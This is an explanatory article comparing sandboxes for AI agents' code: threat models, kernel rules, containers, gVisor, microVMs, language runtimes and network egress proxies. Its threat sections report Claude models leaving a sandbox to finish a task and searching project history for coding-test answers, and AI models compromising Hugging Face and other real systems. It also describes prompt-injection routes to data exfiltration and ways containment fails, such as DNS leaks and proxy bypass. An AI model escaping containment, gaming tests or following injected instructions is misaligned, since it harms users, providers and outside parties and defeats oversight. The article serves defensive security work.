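# Sandboxes for code run by AI agents: the products, and how companies that sell them protect themselves

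## What is an agent sandbox, and whom does it protect?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, edit files and call online services as well as produce text. An agent sandbox is an environment that limits which files, other programs, networks, passwords and keys the agent's code can reach. Programmers were using sandboxes to run software they didn't trust long before agents existed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) applies almost the same idea to agents, recommending that each component an agent can execute run under explicit limits, with a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone has granted them.

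People can review a conventional program before it runs, but an agent generates its commands during the task, so there is no finished program to review in advance. Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that these commands depend on the model, the prompt and every piece of content the agent has taken in along the way. A log file or a web page can therefore change what the agent does next.

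### From a request to a command

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one small task through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. A program on the user's laptop, called the harness, collects the text the model needs: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the sandbox and its writable folders, the name of the current folder, and the user's request. The harness then sends this text to the model, which runs in the cloud.

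The model can only send back text, so it cannot act on the laptop directly. The text is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. In Bolin's example, it is a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the printed contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model returns a message for the user instead of another request, sometimes after hundreds of requests for one task.

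The risk arises when the harness starts the command. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs by default with the permissions of a real user. Without further limits, a command the model requests could do anything the user could, including deleting a year of work.

The operating system usually enforces that further limit. A program such as `cat` cannot read a disk by itself. It has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs also use system calls to get memory, start other programs and send data over the network. The kernel can therefore enforce a rule whatever the command is and whatever reasoning led to it. When Codex runs a command, the operating system launches it with reduced permissions, and every program that the command starts inherits them. OpenAI's documentation gives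 examples such as version control, package managers and test runners.

With the default settings that Wiesen describes, a command can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the folder where the user is working and cannot use the internet. For example, `cat README.md` succeeds, but overwriting a file elsewhere on the disk fails. The operating system enforces these limits. The harness also describes them to the model in the prompt, but this only reduces wasted attempts. Approval is a separate control that determines when the agent must ask a person before crossing a limit.

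The safety of letting commands read almost anywhere depends on the network rule, which stops a command from sending a private file out. But whatever the agent reads still goes to the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that their prompts and files go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

A process restricted in this way still shares a kernel with everything else on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox. A container, which is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network, also shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so code inside it makes system calls to that kernel instead of the host's.

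### The loop and the code it runs

The sandbox in Bolin's example encloses the command but not the harness. It covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that the user has added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other services, have to enforce their own limits.

Claude Code has the same gap. Its built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but the file-editing tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) run directly on the host. Anthropic does not consider this sandbox sufficient for fully unattended runs, and it lists other setups that put the entire Claude Code process inside the boundary. Developers who say they run Claude Code in a sandbox may therefore have quite different protection, depending on the setup.

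The loop could also run on a provider's servers in the same container as the code. Anthropic built the first version of Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers, this way and then abandoned the design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives two reasons. If the container failed, the session was lost. Code that Claude generated also ran next to credentials, so a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, could expose them just by getting Claude to inspect its own environment. The harness now runs outside the container and treats it as another tool, sending it commands and receiving text back. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to Claude and can start a new container. The credentials stay where generated code cannot reach them.

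OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same division to developers. The harness keeps logins, billing, audit logs and human approvals, and the sandbox gets the files and any narrow credentials the work requires. OpenAI says putting both in one place is still convenient for prototypes.

Moving the loop out of the sandbox also creates a risk, because the loop becomes a more privileged program that accepts text from a less trusted one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also keeps its testing software outside the sandbox and sends commands in. Its publication *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack that software through what it sends back. Separation is still the better choice where credentials are at stake, because an attacker then needs a flaw in the harness, whereas in the shared container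 they only had to persuade the model.

### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the dangers into three groups. The first is user misuse, which includes users who want to skip an annoying check, users who approve a destructive command without understanding it, and users who mean harm.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Stronger models misread situations less often and make fewer obvious errors than weaker ones, but they are better at finding a way around a restriction, especially one that nobody thought to write down.

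Another threat comes from external attackers, who reach the agent through its tools, its files or the network. They may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

These groups help a company decide what to repair after a failure, but they matter much less for the sandbox itself. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for Mac computers, treats the agent as the adversary, with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility. Podala Narasimha's list of adversaries includes a "benign failure", in which a mistaken model or a runaway feedback loop does the damage without an attacker. Podala Narasimha argues more broadly that the model must not count as a security boundary at all. Training and instructions make misbehaviour less likely but don't rule it out.

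Anthropic describes the risk of an agent as having two components, the likelihood of a failure and the damage that one could do. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected damage = *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent does something harmful and *D* is the damage that follows. Better training and filters that inspect what the agent reads both lower *p*. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A patient attacker's success rate would be closer to the second figure.

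Small chances also add up over many tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing harmfully on each task, and the failures are independent. A company that gives it 10,000 tasks then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, of at least one such failure. At that scale the company should plan for a failure, but it can still control *D*. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access. If code can write to only one folder and has no network access, the worst it can do to the user's files is ruin that folder, whatever caused the failure.

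The formula flatters sandboxes a little, though, because it leaves out the chance that the sandbox itself gives way. Call that chance *q*, given that the agent is already misbehaving, and split the damage into what is possible inside the sandbox and what is possible outside it:

expected damage = *p* × [(1 − *q*) × *D*(inside) + *q* × *D*(outside)]

If the damage outside the sandbox would be 1,000 times the damage inside, and the sandbox fails in one such case out of a hundred, about nine-tenths of the expected damage comes from those failures. The sandbox also affects *p*. Anthropic considers it an advantage that a tight perimeter lets people relax their oversight, so that an agent can work without asking permission for each action. That is a sensible trade if the perimeter is tight, but otherwise the user gives up supervision and gets little in return.

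### Two boundaries, four parties

Prasakis describes two boundaries around a sandbox. The "south boundary" faces the host and is meant to stop the code inside from installing malware on the machine or deleting or altering the owner's files. Threats cross it only from the sandbox to the host. The "north boundary" faces every other machine, on the local network as well as the internet. Traffic that leaves the sandbox across it is called egress. The north boundary keeps data inside the sandbox from leaking out and protects outsiders from the agent. Threats cross this boundary in both directions, because hostile material can also come in.

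Limiting only file access or only network access is not much use. Anthropic says that without network limits, a compromised Claude Code agent could send away the user's private keys, and without file limits, it could get out of the sandbox and gain network access. UK AISI's guidance for testers covers the same two dimensions, host and network, and adds a third, tooling, which means restricting the tools a model may use.

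Who benefits from each boundary depends on who owns the host. For an agent on a laptop, the south boundary protects the user's machine and the north boundary protects the data that the user has let the agent see. Many people appear to have neither. In an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents, Prasakis found that 26 (38.2%) currently ran a sandbox and 35 had never used one. The respondents came from Prasakis's professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of them worked in security, so the share of ordinary users who run one could well be lower. But some respondents used Codex and may have been inside its default sandbox without counting it. The survey is only a hint that adoption is patchy, and Prasakis treats it as such.

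On a provider's machines, the same boundaries protect different people. When Claude runs code for a user of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, none of that code touches the user's computer. Anthropic therefore describes the job there as protecting its own infrastructure and protecting its tenants (customers who share its machines) from one another. The host now belongs to the provider, and the provider's other servers are on the same network, beyond the north boundary. A hosted sandbox that is cut off from the internet still leaves the provider exposed if code inside can reach internal services.

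Tenants also need protection from each other. Containers on one machine share its kernel, and Podala Narasimha notes that a single kernel flaw can be enough for code to escape. Even without an escape, if a provider reuses a sandbox for a new customer, whatever the last customer left behind can affect the new one. Podala Narasimha recommends a fresh sandbox for every session to prevent this.

The fourth party is everyone else on the internet, and AI models have already broken into some of their systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as well as parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports no effect on its customers' data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained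 unauthorised access to real-world systems during testing before release. Unlike a laptop owner, who can switch a sandbox on, or a tenant, who can choose another provider, an outside company is protected only by its own defences and the north boundary of a sandbox it probably doesn't know about.

### Protecting oneself and selling to others

A company can be on either side of this arrangement, and OpenAI is on both with its agent Codex. OpenAI (2026) describes how it restricts Codex on its own engineers' machines. Settings that employees cannot override allow Codex to run only in read-only mode or in a mode that can write to the workspace. A network policy allows connections to expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In this role OpenAI sets the limits, and its own systems are the first to be harmed if those limits are too loose.

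OpenAI is also a seller. Its *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced the launch, on 10 September 2026, of a service through which other businesses build agents on the Codex harness. OpenAI runs the agent's loop, but the customer decides where the code runs. OpenAI's *Architecture* lists options that include a sandbox hosted by OpenAI, a laptop and the customer's own container. OpenAI creates and manages the hosted sandbox, but the customer configures its packages, files and network access, and could therefore give a well-built sandbox far more network access than the task requires. Customers who bring their own environment take on more of the work, from starting the machine to shutting it down. Similarly, Anthropic states that customers who host their own cloud sessions of Claude Code are responsible for isolation, control of outbound network traffic and the credentials for code repositories.

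## How do the isolation techniques work, and what does each cost?

Every sandbox needs a component that refuses forbidden requests. The five common designs differ in which component does this and how much code must work correctly to block those requests. To compare them, suppose an agent's script tries to open `data.csv` in the project folder, which it may read, and the user's private login key, which it may not. On Linux without a sandbox, the script makes an `openat` system call for each file, and the host's kernel opens any file the user has permission to open.

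### Rules on an ordinary process

The lightest designs run the script as a normal process on the host, under extra rules that the kernel enforces. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a program give the kernel a list of folders that a process may read or write. When the script calls `openat`, the kernel checks the path against the list, so it opens `data.csv` but refuses to open the key. Seccomp, another Linux feature, can block whole types of system calls, but it cannot filter them by file path, because the call contains only the path's memory address and the filter cannot read what is stored there.

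Bubblewrap launches programs using namespaces, the Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the system, and controls which folders appear in that view. If the user's home folder is left out, a script that tries to read a key stored there gets a "file not found" error. Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, works more like Landlock. The kernel checks a process's operations against a policy for that process.

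All four tools rely on the host's kernel to restrict the script, which still sends its system calls to that kernel. The boundary depends on every part of the kernel that the script can reach. *Introduction to gVisor security*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source sandbox, describes such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". gVisor is a rival to these tools, but the description is fair. A serious kernel flaw could give the script the kernel's own powers, which on a laptop means access to everything the owner has.

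A seccomp filter is strictest when it permits only the system calls that one program needs, but an agent may run a compiler, a browser and a database. A filter that permits everything these programs need leaves most of the kernel exposed. Some calls are also hard to filter. Programs use `ioctl` to send commands to many kinds of device, so permitting it for one purpose can also permit many unrelated operations.

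In return, these tools start quickly because they don't have to boot a second kernel or prepare a disk image. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives a start time of about 30 milliseconds (ms) for bubblewrap and Firejail, a similar launcher.

### Sandlock: fixed rules and decisions at run time

Someone has to write fixed rules before the agent decides what to run. Installing a package, for instance, requires the network, but the tests that follow usually don't, so one set of rules for the whole job must either block the installation or leave the network open during the tests. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox, to deal with this problem without administrator rights.

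Sandlock has the kernel enforce every rule that can be decided in advance. Landlock limits which folders the code can read and write, and seccomp blocks dangerous system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. When a call can't be decided in advance, seccomp pauses it and notifies a supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it, or carry out the operation itself and return the result.

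With fixed rules alone, the kernel handles both of the script's `openat` calls without the supervisor. Sandlock also offers a reversible workspace, where the supervisor handles file operations. It lets the script read the original `data.csv` but redirects any changes to a separate copy, which the user can later accept or discard.

This kind of supervisor has long been vulnerable to a second thread in the sandboxed program changing a call's arguments after the supervisor checks them but before the kernel uses them. For network connections, Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination address once, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection. Before it lets the script start another program, it freezes every process that could alter the arguments. Sandlock leaves path restrictions to Landlock, which doesn't have this weakness. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce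 a rule safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

Developers can also attach their own code to the supervisor. That code could detect when installation ends and the tests begin, then cut off network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on command names for protection, since hostile code can rename a tool or write its own, so the name serves only as a cue to tighten the rules that the kernel enforces.

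Nvidia's OpenShell, another system for running agents, divides the work in a similar way. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Landlock limits the file paths the agent can use, while seccomp traps its network calls and a separate supervisor allows or blocks them.

Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock on a Linux workstation with 8 GB of memory. Running `echo`, a program that prints a line of text, took about 6 ms in Sandlock, of which the sandbox added 5 ms. Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly 260 ms, about 44 times as long. They also tested Redis, a database that makes many system calls for very little computation. It handled 75,200 write requests per second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference within measurement noise. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed.

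The Redis test used only fixed rules, however, so it shows that the kernel's part adds little overhead but gives little evidence about the supervisor's. In a separate test, two sandboxed programs exchanged short network messages through the supervisor, and the typical round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase is negligible beside a call to an AI model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Wang and Zheng don't report how much the supervisor slows file access, which could matter for a large software build because it can open thousands of files.

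They also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused the right operations, and it passed them all. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they didn't test Sandlock against an attacker. Its protection depends on the host's kernel and the supervisor being sound. Its memory limit is also weaker than the kernel's own limits against code that deliberately tries to use up the machine's memory.

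### Containers

A container combines several kernel features. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) lists namespaces, cgroups (limits on processor time and memory), seccomp, and a separate file tree. When the script calls `openat`, the host's kernel looks up the path in the container's tree. It finds `data.csv` if someone has attached the project folder, but it finds the key only if someone has also attached the home folder.

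A container relies on the host's kernel to enforce its limits, as rules on an ordinary process do, so the same kernel code has to be free of flaws. The container mainly adds convenience, because it has its own libraries and tools and an agent can install software without changing the host's.

Agache and colleagues consider seccomp, which restricts the system calls a program can make, the most important security boundary in a container. Each call a provider blocks makes the kernel harder to attack but also breaks some programs. According to their paper, a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical installation of Ubuntu from 2015 needed 224, plus 52 kinds of `ioctl` command.

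Isolation accounts for little of the 260 ms that Docker needed. Bubblewrap uses some of the same kernel features and starts in a fraction of the time, and gVisor's *Performance Guide* attributes most of the container start time in its own tests to Docker itself. *NitroBox*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, cites recent studies showing that creating, running and resetting containers substantially slows the training of agents. The paper attributes this overhead largely to central management software.

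Whether the delay matters depends on how often the agent gets a new sandbox. Wang and Zheng say that an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each command would add about 8 seconds of waiting, while Sandlock would add less than a fifth of a second. A container that lasts for the whole session adds its 260 ms delay only once, but any damage from one command is still there when the next one runs.

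### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host without requiring a virtual machine. This kernel, the Sentry, is from the host's point of view an ordinary program. Its developers wrote a new version of Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. When the script calls `openat`, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it.

The Sentry never passes the script's call on to the host. It can answer some calls itself. If the script requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a table that exists only inside the sandbox. To open a real file, the Sentry needs the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more privilege. The Gofer opens `data.csv` and gives the Sentry a handle for reading it. The Gofer doesn't open the key, because the sandbox's configuration doesn't include the home folder.

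Edera, which sells a competing sandbox, notes that current versions of gVisor use a faster arrangement by default. The Gofer supplies handles in advance, and the Sentry makes the file calls itself, relative to those handles. gVisor's *Security Model* normally bars the Sentry from opening files on the host, but makes an exception for this mode. This gives the Sentry slightly more contact with the host's kernel. An operator who doesn't want that can leave all file operations to the Gofer.

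According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to escape. An attacker who exploits only the Sentry is still inside a tightly restricted process, which in the standard configuration cannot start other programs or open its own network connections on the host. This argument is based on gVisor's design, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite published vulnerabilities in the Sentry's network code. gVisor also has no defence of its own against side channels, which leak information through shared hardware such as the processor's caches.

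The slowdown depends heavily on what the program does. Pure computation runs at full speed because the processor executes the program's instructions directly. System calls are slower because gVisor intercepts them. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant*, a 2021 gVisor article, put the overhead of interception at about 800 nanoseconds per call, when a native call took about 70. gVisor has since changed its default method of interception, so those figures are largely outdated. The *Performance Guide* still predicts that Redis will remain difficult.

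*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and about 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. It describes both as acceptable because the agent waits 500 to 3,000 ms for each model response. That reasoning is sound for an agent that mostly waits, but less so for one that spends an hour running tests.

gVisor also limits compatibility, because a program can use only the kernel features that gVisor's developers have rewritten. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports a test of this at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers ran 74,379 coding tasks both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. The ordinary containers produced the correct result in 86.78% of cases, and gVisor in 85.18%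 at first and 86.91% after repairs.

One fault made `tmux`, a program that keeps terminal sessions open, use 96.6% of a processor core under gVisor, compared with almost nothing in an ordinary container. The cause was a single system call that gVisor handled differently from Linux. Failures were concentrated in a few projects, and one repair often fixed hundreds of cases.

Tan and colleagues conclude that switching to gVisor barely reduces correctness. On average that seems right, though gVisor's small final lead isn't evidence that it is better. It beat ordinary Linux by three percentage points on one set of 1,632 tasks. Better compatibility can hardly explain that result, so the noise is clearly larger than the overall gap. On a set of 89 terminal tasks, gVisor still scored two tasks lower after the repairs. A team with unusual software should run its own comparison.

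### MicroVMs

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel, and a hypervisor uses processor support to keep the virtual machine apart from the host. On Linux, the hypervisor usually consists of KVM, which is part of the host's kernel, and a virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program that supplies the virtual disk and network card. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly because its VMM and guest kernel leave out most of the usual features. Firecracker is a VMM for running microVMs. Kata Containers runs each container inside a lightweight virtual machine and can use several VMMs. libkrun is a library that lets other programs start microVMs on Linux or macOS.

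In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel handles the script's `openat` call. If `data.csv` is already in the guest's memory, nothing leaves the virtual machine. Otherwise the guest kernel requests the blocks it needs from its virtual disk, and Firecracker reads them from a disk image on the host. The host's kernel doesn't have to interpret the script's path. The login key isn't on the virtual disk, so the guest kernel can't open it.

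Firecracker's designers chose disk blocks over shared folders for security. File systems are large and complicated, and a guest that can only request blocks can reach little of the host's file-system code. But an agent often needs to work on the user's live project folder, and a product that shares this folder directly with the microVM loses part of the protection.

The boundary holds only if KVM, the VMM and the processor work correctly. The guest kernel doesn't have to, because the design assumes it is hostile. In 2020 Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, whereas QEMU, an older and more general VMM, had over 1.4 million. KVM adds another 120,000. Firecracker also has a second layer, the "jailer", which puts the VMM in its own restricted process that can use only 24 system calls. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is still confined to that process. A serious flaw in KVM is worse,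 because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker booted to application code in less than 125 ms and that one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second. These speeds depend on a stripped-down guest. In the same setup, Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 ms to the boot time, and a network interface added about 20 ms.

Recent figures are similar. Wang and Zheng list roughly 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor, but didn't measure either themselves. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox built on Firecracker, gives boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

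Providers can hide the delay by keeping a pool of microVMs that have already booted. Agache and colleagues calculate the average size of the pool with Little's law, a result from queueing theory:

pool size = creation rate × creation time

If each microVM takes 0.125 seconds to start, the pool needs one spare machine to supply 8 per second and 100 to supply 800 per second. Slow starts cost money even when customers don't notice them, because the spare machines occupy memory.

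Two papers measured Firecracker's memory use in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. The 2020 paper counted only the memory the VMM used beyond what was assigned to the guest, which was about 3 MB for each Firecracker microVM and about 131 MB for QEMU. *Offering Microsecond-Scale Cross-VM Core Elasticity on Colocated Lightweight Virtual Machines* (2026) measured the total host memory in use while a guest with 128 MB ran a "Hello World" program. Firecracker used 50.5 MB, and Kata used 170.3 or 337.7 MB depending on its VMM. These totals include memory used by the guest itself, so they don't show that Firecracker's overhead has grown.

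In the same measurements, Firecracker used only 2.5 MB in total when it ran Unikraft, a system that builds a minimal kernel around a single application. The Linux guest therefore appears to use most of the 50.5 MB. An agent that needs a shell, a compiler and a package manager can't easily do without that guest, so most of this memory use is hard to avoid.

System calls that the guest kernel can handle by itself don't leave the virtual machine, which is an advantage over gVisor for some demanding programs. Programs slow down when they move data across the virtual machine's boundary. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest reached around 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of over 340,000, and about 15 gigabits per second of network traffic compared with 44 on the host. Agache and colleagues expected to remove the disk limit, so current versions may be much faster.

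MicroVMs also need access to the processor's virtualisation features, which many rented cloud machines don't provide. Some clouds do allow one virtual machine to run inside another, so Tan and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they say that microVMs have to run on physical servers. But nesting can be slow, and gVisor's documentation says that gVisor's hardware-assisted mode performs poorly in nested virtual machines. Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary, cheaper virtual machines.

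### Language runtimes

The last design doesn't let the script make system calls. The script can only call functions supplied by the runtime that executes it. WebAssembly and V8 isolates both work this way. WebAssembly is an instruction format that programs from many languages can be translated into, and a runtime executes the result. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, can run several isolates, each with its own memory, inside one process.

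If the runtime supplies a function for opening files, that function checks the path and calls `openat` for the script, so it can open `data.csv` and block access to the key. Without such a function, both attempts fail before any request reaches the kernel.

The runtime has to be free of flaws, including in its compiler, which turns the code into machine instructions, and in every function the runtime supplies. A flaw may let an attacker control the runtime's process, which with isolates can also contain other people's programs. Agache and colleagues say that running several workloads in one process also makes it harder to resist Spectre, a family of attacks in which code infers the contents of memory it has no permission to read. Putting each customer's code in a separate process helps, and the operating system can then restrict that process as well.

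Language runtimes avoid the overhead of a separate kernel, and isolates also avoid the overhead of a separate process, but they restrict what the agent can run. Amazon rejected them for its hosting services because customers had to be able to run any Linux program. Coding agents usually need this too, because they use compilers, version control and package managers. A runtime is a better fit for an agent that only writes short scripts to transform data.

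### Access to GPUs

Most commands that a coding agent runs don't need a GPU, the type of processor used to train and run AI models. The agent's own model usually runs elsewhere. But an agent that trains models or processes video may need a GPU, and then the isolation technique matters.

An ordinary process or a container can use the GPU through the host's driver. This is simple and fast, but isolation then also depends on the driver being free of flaws. Tan and colleagues describe gVisor as more GPU-friendly than microVMs, but give no measurements. Firecracker's developers started from another VMM's code and removed its GPU driver and its support for USB and other devices to keep the program small.

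A virtual machine can also control a physical device directly, which gives it nearly the speed of the bare hardware. Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that hardware could not yet support this for thousands of short-lived virtual machines. A provider that gives a sandbox a GPU this way can't share that GPU with other sandboxes at the same time.

### Are microVMs safer than containers?

The usual argument for microVMs is that containers share the host's kernel, so one serious flaw may expose the host and every container on it. In a microVM, the same flaw in the guest kernel gives an attacker control of only that microVM. To reach the host, the attacker needs another flaw, in a much smaller body of code.

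Agache and colleagues cite some evidence for this. One study found that only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code, which is the code a VMM mostly relies on in Amazon's experience. Another found that the host's kernel runs fewer of its functions when a program runs in a virtual machine than when it runs directly on the host. Some developers of competing designs agree. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, and Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own Sandlock when hostile customers share a machine. A well-configured microVM is therefore safer than an ordinary container against code that attacks the kernel.

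A microVM is not necessarily safer than the alternatives. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that a virtual machine's security depends on what the host exposes to it. Code in the host's kernel that imitates hardware devices can be more complicated than a simple system call, and the supporting programs often run without a sandbox. gVisor's developers have an interest in making this argument, but Firecracker's designers evidently shared the concern, since they kept the number of devices small and built the jailer.

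Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents escaped both containers and virtual machines by exploiting misconfigurations and software flaws. Their proposed design, Airlock, puts the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces the agent's rules in another. The processor and its firmware protect each machine from the other and from the host, so an agent that takes over its own virtual machine still cannot change the rules or the logs.

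In tests on a small Arm development board, Airlock lowered file-system performance and increased network delay for short messages by less than 15% each, but it cut network throughput by half or more. It is still a prototype, and it depends on the hardware, the firmware and the second virtual machine being sound. It also cannot stop an agent from doing harm with access the rules allow.

Prasakis, whose SideKernel sandbox uses microVMs, accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but doesn't claim that they isolate better than tools such as Seatbelt. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but also enforces a specific policy inside it. How it compares with a microVM depends on which attacks the sandbox is supposed to stop and how well each one is built. Prasakis leaves that comparison to future research.

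Which sandbox protects better depends on the threat. If hostile code tries to exploit the kernel, a microVM has a clear advantage over Seatbelt or Landlock. But if an agent mistakenly tries to delete a folder outside the project, a Seatbelt policy that allows changes only in the project folder will prevent it, while a microVM that shares the user's entire home folder won't. In the earlier formula for expected damage, the isolation technique mainly affects *q*, the chance that the sandbox fails. The configuration determines *D*(inside), the damage that is possible when the sandbox works perfectly.

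The designs can also be combined. Tencent runs gVisor inside virtual machines. Before Firecracker, Amazon gave each customer of its Lambda service a separate virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's own programs. It makes sense to use the stronger boundary between customers, despite its extra overhead, because they have no reason to trust each other.

The start times in the table come from different tests, and those marked "about" (bubblewrap, gVisor and Firecracker) are approximate, so only large differences are meaningful.

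| Design | What decides whether the file opens | What must fail for an escape to the host | Start time | Other costs | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (Landlock, seccomp, bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | Host's kernel | Host's kernel | 6 ms for Sandlock, about 30 ms for bubblewrap (2026) | Redis at native speed under Sandlock's fixed rules (2026) | Through the host's driver |
| Container | Host's kernel, using the container's file tree | Host's kernel | Roughly 260 ms with Docker (2026) | Redis at 76% of native speed with Docker (2026) | Through the host's driver |
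| gVisor | Sentry, with files from the Gofer | Sentry and host's kernel | About 200 ms (2026) | No slowdown on computation; 20–40% on sequential file reads (2026) | Easier than with microVMs, according to Tan and colleagues |
| MicroVM (Firecracker, Kata, libkrun) | Guest kernel | KVM, or the VMM and any sandbox around it | Firecracker: under 125 ms (2020), about 100 ms to the low hundreds (2026) | Total memory with a 128 MB guest: 50.5 MB for Firecracker, 170–338 MB for Kata (2026) | Firecracker's developers removed the GPU driver; direct control of a device is possible in some virtual machines |
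| Language runtime (WebAssembly, V8 isolates) | Runtime | Runtime, and any sandbox around its process | No separate kernel to boot | Cannot run ordinary Linux programs unchanged | Only through functions that the runtime supplies |

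## How do sandboxes limit network access and protect passwords and keys?

Code inside a microVM can send a customer's files to a stranger without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. It needs only permission to read the files and a network connection. The isolation techniques compared above don't prevent this, because they guard the boundary with the host (the south boundary) and the data leaves over the network (the north boundary). *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a code repository in which someone has hidden an instruction to upload private data. The agent's program can follow the instruction without touching the host. It could also probe a company's internal servers, or use any key it finds to call another service. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company that sells a sandbox with a firewall, but the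 argument applies to any sandbox.

Cutting off the network would stop this, and it is the right choice for a script that only transforms a file. But many agents have to fetch a repository, install a package or query a database. Most sandboxes can therefore route outgoing traffic through a proxy, a program between the sandbox and the network that decides which requests to let through.

### From the script to the proxy

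An agent's script might download a package from `pypi.org`, the main public collection of Python packages, and then try to send `data.csv` to a server unfamiliar to the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how Claude Code's local sandbox handles such requests. The script has no direct internet connection and can reach the internet only through a socket, a channel between programs on the same machine, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox.

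The script sends the proxy the hostname it wants to reach, and the proxy checks it against an allowlist, the list of destinations that the user or an administrator permits. Because `pypi.org` is on the list, the proxy connects to the site and passes data in both directions. The proxy holds back the request to the unknown server, which isn't listed, and Claude Code asks the user whether to refuse the request, allow it once or allow the site permanently.

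This only works if the code has no other way to reach the network. Some products just set a variable that programs are supposed to read to find the proxy, and a program can ignore it. *Networking*, part of the documentation for Union.ai's sandboxes, warns that hostile code can bypass an allowlist of this kind. It recommends blocking the network completely for untrusted code and copying in whatever data the code needs. On Vercel, by contrast, the host redirects every outgoing TCP connection (the usual kind for web traffic) to a firewall outside the microVM, where the sandboxed code can't switch it off, according to Tuttle.

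The firewall also has to cover DNS, the system that turns a hostname into a numerical address. A lookup sends the name to an outside server, so it can carry data out even when every other connection is closed. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* applies the domain allowlist to lookups as well, but a policy that allows only numerical address ranges leaves them unrestricted. Once a customer of E2B, which also rents sandboxes to developers, allows any domain, E2B permits all traffic to a public DNS server run by Google. Adding that server to the blocklist has no effect, and customers have to change a separate setting to close this gap.

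When customers test these rules, a blocked connection may look successful from inside the sandbox, because E2B's firewall has to accept a connection before it can tell where the connection is going. E2B advises customers to check for a reply from the destination.

### What a hostname can decide

Most web traffic uses TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A program starts a TLS connection by sending the hostname unencrypted, and everything after this opening exchange is encrypted. A proxy can read the hostname and forward the rest without decrypting it. Anthropic uses this approach in Claude Code's local sandbox, and Vercel uses it for ordinary allowed domains.

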